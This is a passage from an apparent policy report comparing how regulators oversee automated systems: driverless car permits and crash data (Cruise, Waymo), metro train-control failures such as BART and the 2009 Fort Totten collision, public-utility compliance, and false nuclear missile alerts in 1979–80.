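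But better engines, simulators, ground-proximity warnings and collision-avoidance equipment arrived in the same decades, and regulators have certified no comparable group of airliners without delegating. The European regulator also relies on approved engineers at Airbus, so comparing Airbus with Boeing wouldn't isolate the effect of delegation. The 737 MAX does show that a regulator that delegates needs enough engineers of its own to notice when a manufacturer changes a critical system.

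## Driverless cars: private fleets under permits and crash reporting

No federal agency approves a new American car before it goes on sale. An airliner needs a type certificate from the FAA, but a carmaker itself certifies that its vehicles meet federal standards, such as those for brakes, lights and airbags. None of those standards includes a test of a computer that does all the driving. A company that wants to run driverless cars therefore answers to a federal regulator that acts mostly after something has gone wrong, and to states that decide whether the cars may use their roads.

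Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now provides more than half a million trips a week in over ten cities.

### Federal recalls and state permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects and can order a recall, although companies usually recall their vehicles first. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first they had to report almost any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives the example of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the one at which human drivers must call the police.

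The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't work out how often the competitors' cars crash per mile.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the service to the public. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have the first kind of permit and six have the second. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public.

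Companies that test cars in California must also report each year how often a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV cautions that it did not design these reports for comparisons. A company whose drivers take over at the first sign of trouble would look worse than one whose drivers wait.

In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict part of a company's service without suspending the whole permit, and let police cite the company for its cars' traffic violations. Emergency officials can also send an electronic request for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

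### Attempts to write national rules

Bob Latta, an Ohio congressman, has introduced versions of a national driverless-vehicle bill since 2017. The latest, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require federal safety standards for automated driving by September 2027. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* explains that the draft would replace the Standing General Order with a national crash database and require some commercial operators to report their mileage. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* reports that the bill would also stop states from banning automated vehicles "in whole or in part". States could no longer demand crash data that companies already send to the federal database. These limits could weaken California's permit powers, depending on how courts interpret the bill. A House panel voted 12 to 11 in February to advance it.

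The BUILD America 250 Act, a broader transport bill that includes rules for driverless trucks, cleared a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. Manufacturers would still certify their own trucks, but they would have to support the certification with a safety case, a documented argument that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Neither bill had become law by June 2026, and California was still using its own powers freely in November.

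In June 2026 NHTSA also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, and in July the administration was working on requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Rules on behaviour would fill the largest gap in the federal standards. The 2025 amendment on crash reports, the clearest change already in force, reduced what companies have to disclose.

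### Cruise in October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the road after a minor collision, so it pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

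By the following afternoon more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Cruise staff met regulators that day and played them a video of the crash, expecting it to show the dragging. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise's statements to the press and its first written report to NHTSA also left it out. The DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop, while Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The DMV got a full copy on 13 October.

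On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It had found the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology, according to *California Suspends GM's Cruise Robotaxis Citing Safety Risks* (Dnistran, 2023). The state had given Cruise full access to San Francisco only two months earlier. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days after the suspension, it halted driverless service across the country.

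The penalties came much later and were small. Cruise paid $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The three penalties total about 0.02 per cent of that, so they can hardly have influenced the decision. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more.

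### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those expected of human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes its crashes from its reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

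| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo reports the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the other counts are calculated from those. Waymo plots its own confidence intervals on a chart. The intervals in the table are approximate, calculated from the counts on the assumption that crashes are independent and the human crash rate has no error.

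The human benchmark comes from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding those on freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Nationally there are about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing human crashes per mile with one company's crashed vehicles per mile would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

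Waymo also adjusts for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total. This raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82.

The largest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. It had 7 pedestrian injury crashes against an expected 93. The improvement is smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A careful driver can do much less to avoid being hit from behind than to avoid hitting the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 per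 cent less often.

### Can the figures be trusted?

Waymo's staff chose the methods, and the company has a lot to gain from a good result. Waymo responds that journals have peer-reviewed the methods and that anyone can download the data. The study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, is a better answer to this concern. They read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22 per cent met this test, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles of driving.

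That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Because the rate is based on 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own estimate. However, deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, and the study still relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions.

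The choice of benchmark affects the results more than is apparent from the totals. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes, its best result in any large market, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of only 35 per cent in police-reportable crashes. The two figures cover different crashes and years, but they also use different benchmarks. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense districts where its cars work, which produces a much higher human crash rate. Waymo's approach is probably fairer in this respect, although its result depends heavily on this statistical adjustment.

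Critics also object that the human average includes people driving older cars without automatic braking, and people who are drunk or looking at a phone. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that addresses the first point. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for injuries than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. There is no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo replies that its cars replace the full range of drivers on the road. That is reasonable for judging the effect on public safety, but it doesn't show that the software drives better than a good human.

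It's too early to tell whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the American average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's distance would produce about three deaths, so one or two more or fewer would change the conclusion. By the rule of three, a fleet needs 250 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than average, and 1.25 billion to show that it is five times safer. Waymo accepts that it lacks the mileage and points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The results are encouraging, although Waymo ran the simulations itself. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

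Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity and make unusual failures seem less important, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Most of Waymo's trouble with regulators in 2026 concerned dangerous driving that ended without a crash, which supports his view.

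### Recalls by software update

When a driverless fleet has a defect, the company sends new software to every car, often before it files the recall, instead of having each car brought to a dealer as in the past. The recall then serves mainly as a public record of the defect, and NHTSA contributes mainly by checking whether the fix worked.

The Austin school district documented 19 times that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and issued a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. But most of the incidents NHTSA knows about happened after the update. On 6 November 2026 the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo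 says it has had no citations for illegally passing school buses since March.

The pattern was similar on freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in late 2025. On 18 May 2026 seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles and returned to freeways in July with new software. On 5 November three of its cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and officers had to block it with their cruisers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

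On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an "imminent hazard". The company then suspended freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that update two weeks earlier. The other concerned closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

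Nobody was hurt in the November construction-zone incidents, and Waymo's crash statistics exclude freeways. The DMV acted on near misses, which the FAA failed to do at Reagan National Airport. The incidents also show that several cars can make the same mistake on the same day, because the whole fleet runs much the same software. Human drivers don't pose this risk to the same degree.

Across the Cruise and freeway cases, the permit power worked fastest of the regulators' tools.

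| Incident | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, 2 October 2023 | California suspends both driverless permits | 22 days |
| | Cruise recalls its cars | About five weeks |
| | NHTSA penalty | About a year |
| | Criminal fine | About 13 months |
| Waymo in closed lanes, 5 November 2026 | California bars it from freeways | 6 days |
| | Waymo files a recall | 14 days |

The DMV took 22 days to act against Cruise, partly because the company hadn't told it about the dragging. It acted 11 days after it received the full video. A company can stop its own fleet sooner than any regulator can, but Cruise kept its cars running for more than three weeks after its employees knew what had happened.

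Stopping the cars can also cause problems. Waymo's cars stopped in the streets during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, and in July 2026 they added to traffic jams around the city's Independence Day fireworks. In May 2026 Waymo suspended service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

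### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government approval before a vehicle can legally drive itself. Ministers must set safety principles aimed at making such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark. A named company is legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a service without a driver also needs a licensed operator. The government can suspend an authorisation, and the Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, which covers much of what Cruise did. Ministers planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026, so the system has no safety record yet.

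In China, national ministries decide which automated vehicle models may join road trials, and city governments issue permits in stages, from testing with a safety driver to paid rides without one. Cities such as Wuhan and Beijing have allowed large driverless fleets on these terms. Operators publish totals for rides and distance, but China has no public equivalent of NHTSA's crash-by-crash reports, so outsiders can't compare its fleets' crash rates with those of Waymo or of human drivers in China.

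## Metros and utilities: public operators and the problem of regulating them

City metros have used automatic train driving since the 1960s, half a century before driverless taxis. Public bodies own most of these metros. In the United States, the federal government had no power to set safety standards for them until 2012, so safety depended heavily on how well each operator supervised itself.

### How a metro detects its trains

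Automatic train control on a metro has three main parts. Automatic protection keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. Automatic operation drives the train and stops it at stations. Automatic supervision sets routes and adjusts the timetable. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automatic Train Control in Rail Rapid Transit* (1976), written for Congress, concluded that automatic protection was safer than relying on people, but found no clear safety advantage in automatic operation.

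Protection depends on the track circuit. Engineers divide the rails into electrically separate blocks and feed a current into one end of each. At the other end, the current holds up a relay, an electromagnetic switch. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current. The relay then drops under its own weight, and the control system treats the block as occupied.

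The circuit is fail-safe because a broken rail, a loose wire or a power failure also drops the relay, so a fault stops trains unnecessarily. Speed commands work on the same principle. In one common arrangement, 180 pulses a minute through the rails mean a train may proceed, 75 mean it must slow down and prepare to stop, and no pulses mean it must stop. Onboard equipment reads the pulses and applies the brakes if the train is going too fast.

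A fail-safe circuit of this kind works well when a signal is missing but poorly when a fault creates a false signal that resembles a real one, as happened in San Francisco in 1972 and in Washington in 2009.

### BART's three engineers

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) opened its first line in September 1972, almost three years late. Its trains could reach 80 miles per hour under computer control, with one operator on board. Westinghouse had won a $26 million contract for the control system in 1967. BART, a public body, relied on a consortium of private engineering firms to oversee the work.

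Three of BART's engineers thought that nobody was checking the contractors' work properly, according to Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, began writing memos about it in 1969. He predicted that once the whole system was running, a fault would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. Blankenzee, a programmer, had similar concerns, and Bruder, an electrical engineer, objected to the way BART and the consortium supervised installation and testing. Their managers gave vague answers and warned Blankenzee not to become a "troublemaker".

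In late 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who later made them public. The board backed its managers in February 1972, by ten votes to two in most accounts. Management then worked out who had talked to Helix and dismissed all three in early March.

On 2 October, three weeks after the line opened, a train ran through the terminal station at Fremont and into a sandpile that BART had put there to catch runaway trains. Several passengers were injured. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, traced the overrun to the failure of a crystal oscillator, a component that produces a steady electrical frequency. The failure generated the wrong speed command. The train would have stopped if it had received no command at all.

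California's legislature investigated, and several outside reviews followed. Friedlander reported in *Bigger bugs in Bart?* that one review had found the system not completely safe. In another, the research firm Battelle identified dangerous conditions that could arise if several train-detection circuits failed at once. Full operation would require changes to the control system's design. BART later sued its consultants and suppliers for $237.8 million.

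BART also added logic that records where trains have been. The computer treats a block as occupied until the train appears in the next one, so a train can't disappear from the record. Washington's metro, which opened in 1976, calculated speed commands without any record of earlier train positions.

The engineers had not predicted the oscillator failure, but the reviews broadly confirmed their complaint about poor oversight. Hjortsvang told Friedlander that the general manager had accused the three of disloyalty. They sued BART for $885,000 and settled in 1975 for a reported $75,000, partly because they had weakened their case by falsely denying to managers that they were behind Helix's intervention.

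Private contractors built the faulty equipment, but public managers ignored the warnings while promising the public opening dates that Bruder thought unrealistic. As at the FAA, the pressure to ignore bad news did not come from shareholders.

### The collision near Fort Totten

At 4.58 pm on 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train running under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train, and ambulances took 52 others to hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a 738-foot track circuit that had stopped detecting trains.

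The circuit's transmitter sent an audio-frequency signal through the rails to a receiver in the same equipment room. An ageing transmitter module had begun to produce stray pulses, which leaked to the receiver through the metal equipment racks. The receiver responded to them as if they had come through the rails, so the relay stayed up even with a train in the block.

Metro's system sent speed commands only to blocks that it registered as occupied. A train entering the faulty block therefore lost its commands and began to brake. For five days, almost every train rolled through and picked up its commands again in the next block. On 22 June, heavy traffic had slowed train 214, and it stopped entirely inside the faulty block, where the system couldn't detect it.

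Train 112, behind it, had also stopped. After about 39 seconds the control system registered a clear track and sent a command for 55 miles per hour. The operator pressed the emergency brake, but too late to prevent a collision about 48 seconds after the command.

The fault had appeared after a crew replaced part of the circuit on 17 June. The crew leader said the circuit had passed a test at three points. After the accident, investigators repeated the test by placing a wire across the rails to imitate a train's axle. The circuit detected the wire at one end but not in the middle. The crew knew that the circuit was switching between occupied and vacant with no train present, and reported this to the maintenance centre. The centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. A supervisor later told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains."

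The control centre's software could detect some of these faults, but it produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 75 seconds. Roughly 100 of Metro's 3,000 circuits caused most of them. Metro classed all the alarms as minor, and the software cleared each one after a minute if nobody responded. False trains were so common that the software also deleted, without an alarm, any train that had vanished from the display for 30 seconds.

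### The near misses at Rosslyn

Metro had had the same failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a circuit near Rosslyn station stopped detecting trains during the evening rush. Two operators noticed that their automatic trains weren't slowing down and braked by hand. They estimated they had stopped about 50 and 20 feet short of the trains ahead.

Metro's engineers responded well at first. They protected the section the same evening, replaced every part of the circuit and wrote software to search past data for trains that had briefly gone undetected. They also told technicians to test the middle of each circuit as well as the end. However, they never found the cause. When investigators tested the old Rosslyn modules in 2009, they found the same stray pulses as at Fort Totten. Surviving records showed that the circuit had intermittently failed to detect trains since at least 1988.

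None of the Metro technicians whom the NTSB interviewed knew about the new test. The engineers had recommended running the search software every month, but Metro had no records showing that anyone did. The NTSB concluded that the new test would have exposed the fault before the collision if crews had used it at Fort Totten.

The manufacturer shared the blame because its maintenance instructions included no check for stray pulses. Metro had also combined the manufacturer's modules with another company's parts, which the manufacturer had advised against. But mixing parts can't have been the whole cause, since the Rosslyn circuit had used only the original manufacturer's equipment. Between October and December 2009, Metro tested 1,482 circuits and found the same type of fault in 82, eight of them serious enough to need correction.

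### An overseer without powers

Maryland, Virginia and the District of Columbia owned and funded Metro. Their transport departments had also set up its outside safety overseer, the Tri-State Oversight Committee, in 1997. The committee had six members, only one of them full-time, and before the collision it met four times a year. It could review Metro's safety plan and ask for corrections, but it couldn't set standards, impose penalties or force Metro to follow its own rules. Its members needed Metro's permission to enter its property.

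By February 2010, 48 corrective plans from earlier audits and accidents were still open, including two from the Rosslyn near misses. The chairman of Metro's board told the NTSB that the board relied on the general manager to report problems and didn't "second guess" him. The Federal Transit Administration, which funded metros, had no authority to make or enforce general safety rules for them.

Wilson and Rachal's doubts about governments regulating one another fit this arrangement well. But a publicly owned metro could have a stronger regulator. California's Public Utilities Commission, for example, could make and enforce safety rules for the state's public metros.

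Metro's old railcars also made the collision deadlier. In 2006 the NTSB had asked Metro to retire or strengthen its oldest cars after an earlier crash showed how easily they collapsed. Metro replied that strengthening them wasn't feasible and that it would keep them until new ones arrived in 2014. At Fort Totten, the leading car of train 112 lost 63 feet of passenger space, or 84 per cent of its length.

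### The federal takeover and the new commission

A 2012 law gave the Federal Transit Administration power to set and enforce safety standards. It also required states to give their metro regulators enforcement powers and financial independence from the operators. The District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia, which shared oversight of the Washington Metro, were slow to comply. On 12 January 2015 electrical arcing filled one of the Metro's tunnels with smoke, and a passenger died. The NTSB's *Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority L’Enfant Plaza Station Electrical Arcing and Smoke* (2016) is the official accident report.

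In October 2015 the federal government took over Metro's safety oversight, the first time it had done so for any American metro. The NTSB had wanted the Federal Railroad Administration, which had long experience of enforcing safety rules, to do the job, but the transport secretary chose the Transit Administration. When the three governments missed a February 2017 deadline to create a proper overseer, the Transit Administration withheld 5 per cent of certain transit grants. The cut also hurt transit systems elsewhere in Maryland and Virginia that were unconnected to Metro.

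The new Washington Metrorail Safety Commission took over in March 2019. It can enter Metro's property, order repairs, impose fines and suspend service. In October 2021 a train derailed near Arlington Cemetery because the wheels had shifted on one of its axles. Five days later the commission ordered all 748 cars of that model out of service, about 60 per cent of the fleet. Passengers faced long waits for months, but the trains stayed out of use while engineers looked for a solution.

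A threat to close an entire public service may rarely be credible, but a threat to withdraw part of its fleet evidently can be, and the old committee could not have ordered such a withdrawal.

### The return of automatic operation

After the 2009 collision, Metro's operators drove the trains by hand for most of the next fifteen years. The trains still depended on track circuits for protection, so manual driving did not remove the underlying risk. It mainly helped by keeping operators more involved in watching the track and controlling the train. The 1976 assessment had criticised BART for using its operators too little as a backup.

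Attentive operators improve safety only if they are allowed to act on what they notice. In January 1996 a Metro train in automatic mode slid through the snowy Shady Grove station and hit a parked train, killing the operator of the moving train. Controllers had kept the train in automatic mode under a recent Metro policy. Twenty years earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had reported that manual driving was more effective in some bad weather.

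Metro brought back automatic operation on the Red Line in December 2024 and on its other lines in May and June 2025. Operators remain in the cab and can take over. Automatic driving gives a more consistent ride and can shorten journeys, but it is too early to judge its safety from accident figures. Metro had one fatal collision caused by lost train detection in its first 33 years. Even if the risk were unchanged, it would have about a 96 per cent chance of going eighteen months without another.

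### Lines with nobody in the cab

Fully driverless metros have no operator to notice a fault. Lille opened one in 1983 and Vancouver in 1985, and by 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted about 1,000 kilometres of such lines in 42 cities. These metros have had serious accidents, but none of their collisions appears to have killed a passenger.

| Accident | What happened | People hurt |
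|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 1993 | A train failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers | About 200 |
| Yokohama, 2019 | A train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers | More than a dozen |
| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | An empty train with a human driver hit a driverless train | More than 200 |

The Yokohama accident was a failure of fail-safe design. A broken wire cut off the signal that set the motors' direction, and the motors kept their previous setting instead of shutting down. In Kuala Lumpur, control of the empty train had passed from the automatic system to a person, who drove it the wrong way.

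To see roughly what the record can prove, suppose that 300 trains a day run in each direction over 1,000 kilometres of line, covering about 220 million kilometres a year. By the rule of three, five years without a fatal collision would put the upper limit on the rate at about 2.7 fatal collisions per billion train-kilometres. That is a low rate, but many metros with drivers also go decades without a fatal collision. Driverless lines also tend to be newer, and many have platform doors that keep people off the track. The doors carry their own risks, and in January 2022 a passenger died after becoming trapped at the doors of a driverless line in Shanghai.

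The public owner doesn't always operate these lines itself. A public company owns Copenhagen's metro and hires a contractor to run it. In Vancouver, a public company runs the older driverless lines, and a private contractor has run the Canada Line since 2009. Hart and colleagues would class the contracted lines as private while the contracts last. Neither arrangement in Vancouver appears to have had a fatal collision between trains, so the collision record is no reason to prefer one to the other.

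### What power plants and water utilities add

American metros have almost no private operators to compare with public ones. Many power plants, hospitals and water utilities are private, and Konisky and Teodoro used these sectors to test whether public bodies obey regulators less than private ones do.

The air-pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. The water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. Each utility served at least 10,000 people, and about 89 per cent were public.

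The theory behind the study is that public managers find compliance costlier and penalties less threatening than private managers do. In symbols, a manager complies if

K + s < qF + r

Here *K* is the cost of the equipment and work, *s* is the extra trouble of obtaining the money, *q* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *r* is the business lost through a bad reputation. The theory assumes that *K* and *F* are the same for public and private owners. Public managers have a higher *s* and a lower *q* and *r*, so the theory predicts that they will break the rules more often.

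For air pollution, the researchers estimated the chance *p* that a facility broke the rules in a given year:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a + bG + other factors

*G* is 1 for a public facility and 0 for a private one, so a positive *b* means that public facilities break the rules more often than private ones. The other factors included the facility's size, its previous violations, inspections and penalties, local incomes and poverty, and differences between states and years. For water utilities, the researchers used a similar model for the number of violations, with controls for the water source and the system's age.

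| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules in a year | 1 percentage point more likely, or 9% of the average rate | Yes |
| High-priority breach of air rules | 1 percentage point more likely, or 20% of the average rate | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 0.02 more a year, or 14% of the average | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 0.18 more a year, or 29% of the average | Yes |
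| Any sanction after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3% less likely | No |

The percentages for water probably understate the gap between similar utilities. The model's *b* for health violations is 0.48, and e^0.48 is about 1.6, so a public utility would have roughly 60 per cent more violations than an otherwise identical private one. The 14 per cent figure is smaller because it is the gap at a typical utility, which has very few violations, divided by an average that the worst performers raise.

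The evidence for more violations is stronger than the evidence for lighter punishment, where only the result on fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro defend the other two punishment results partly because their data cover nearly every relevant facility. But complete data can't show whether ownership caused a difference, because no facility changed hands as part of the test, and public utilities may have started with older pipes or poorer customers in ways the controls missed. When the researchers extended the air-pollution analysis to all kinds of large facilities, the difference in violations was no longer significant. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro read its detailed results as consistent with their own.

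Pollution is an imperfect guide to the safety of automated trains. Much of the harm from a dirty power plant falls on people who are neither its customers nor its staff. A train crash kills passengers and employees and closes the line, so a metro's managers have more reason to prevent one. The closest parallel to what went wrong in Washington, where Metro failed to make sure that its crews carried out a test they already had, is the failure to test or report on drinking water, which depends mostly on management and much less on the quality of the local river. But a higher rate of missed tests can't be converted into a rate of accidents, because a missed water test often leaves nobody ill, and trains crossed the Rosslyn circuit for at least 17 years before the near misses.

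## Nuclear weapons and missile warning: machinery owned and run by the state

For four decades, American nuclear weapons plants had no outside body responsible for their nuclear safety, not even one with as few powers as Washington Metro's first overseers. The federal government owned the bombs and the factories, wrote the safety rules and decided what the public could know about accidents.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

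Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act a year after Hiroshima. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians whom the president appointed. The Commission owned all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and almost every plant that could produce it. Companies couldn't patent weapons, but they did much of the Commission's work under contract. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state.

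The Act made all data about making nuclear weapons or fissile material secret from the start, whoever produced it, until the Commission chose to release it. Other government information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act allowed the death penalty for anyone who passed on the nuclear data with intent to harm the United States.

The Commission also kept the finished weapons, and the armed forces could take one only on the president's order. President Truman refused a military request for custody in 1948 but transferred the first weapons in 1951, during the Korean War. By the early 1960s the military held most of the stockpile. A 1954 law opened atomic energy to private firms but kept weapons under state control.

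### How a missile warning reaches a decision

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the American network of the time. Infrared satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars tracked the missiles. Computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the readings. Officers interpreted the readings at NORAD, the Pentagon and its backup site, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. A Soviet land-based missile would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less time.

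Satellites and radars detect different physical effects, so the same natural event rarely causes false warnings from both. If each system falsely indicated an attack in one ten-minute period out of 10,000, either alone would cause about five false alarms a year. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same period only about once in 1,900 years.

A fault in the computers that process both sets of readings bypasses this protection. NORAD officials told the senators that computer or communications faults might cause false information to go out two or three times a year. As a safeguard, the satellites and a newer type of radar also sent their readings directly to all four command posts.

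Officers assessed possible attacks in up to three stages.

| Stage | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | Duty officers | 3,703 routine, and 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment conference | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior officials, including the president | None |

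Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed the detection of real objects: a falling rocket body and a Soviet missile launched in a training exercise. Faults inside NORAD caused the other two.

### November 1979: test data on a live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, Congress's auditors, 1981) traced the alarm to simulated data that had accidentally entered the live warning computers. The attack looked plausible because the data came from a test scenario.

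Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command plane had left without him. NORAD later built a centre in Colorado Springs to develop and test software away from the live system.

### June 1980: the failed chip

At 2.26 am on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later more. SAC's duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD saw no attack on its own screens. The warning disappeared, but then SAC's screens showed land-based missiles and the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched ones. During the conferences that followed, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

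NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the communications equipment replaced some of the zeros with twos at random.

Officers became suspicious because the command posts were receiving different numbers, in patterns that made no sense for an attack. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles. On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

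NORAD then removed the missile numbers from the test message and added a check that outgoing messages matched the original data. It also installed a display that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to the other command posts. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct feeds before alerting the crews.

The chip cost 46 cents, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that fixing the chip problem and the test procedures and facilities had cost more than $16 million. It also testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Hart and Goldwater thought the June alarms had brought the country nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. Both views are reasonable. Nobody prepared to launch a missile, but Soviet forces might have noticed the American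 preparations and responded with their own.

There was some confusion after officers recognised the false data, and Senators Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that began in the same way.

### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

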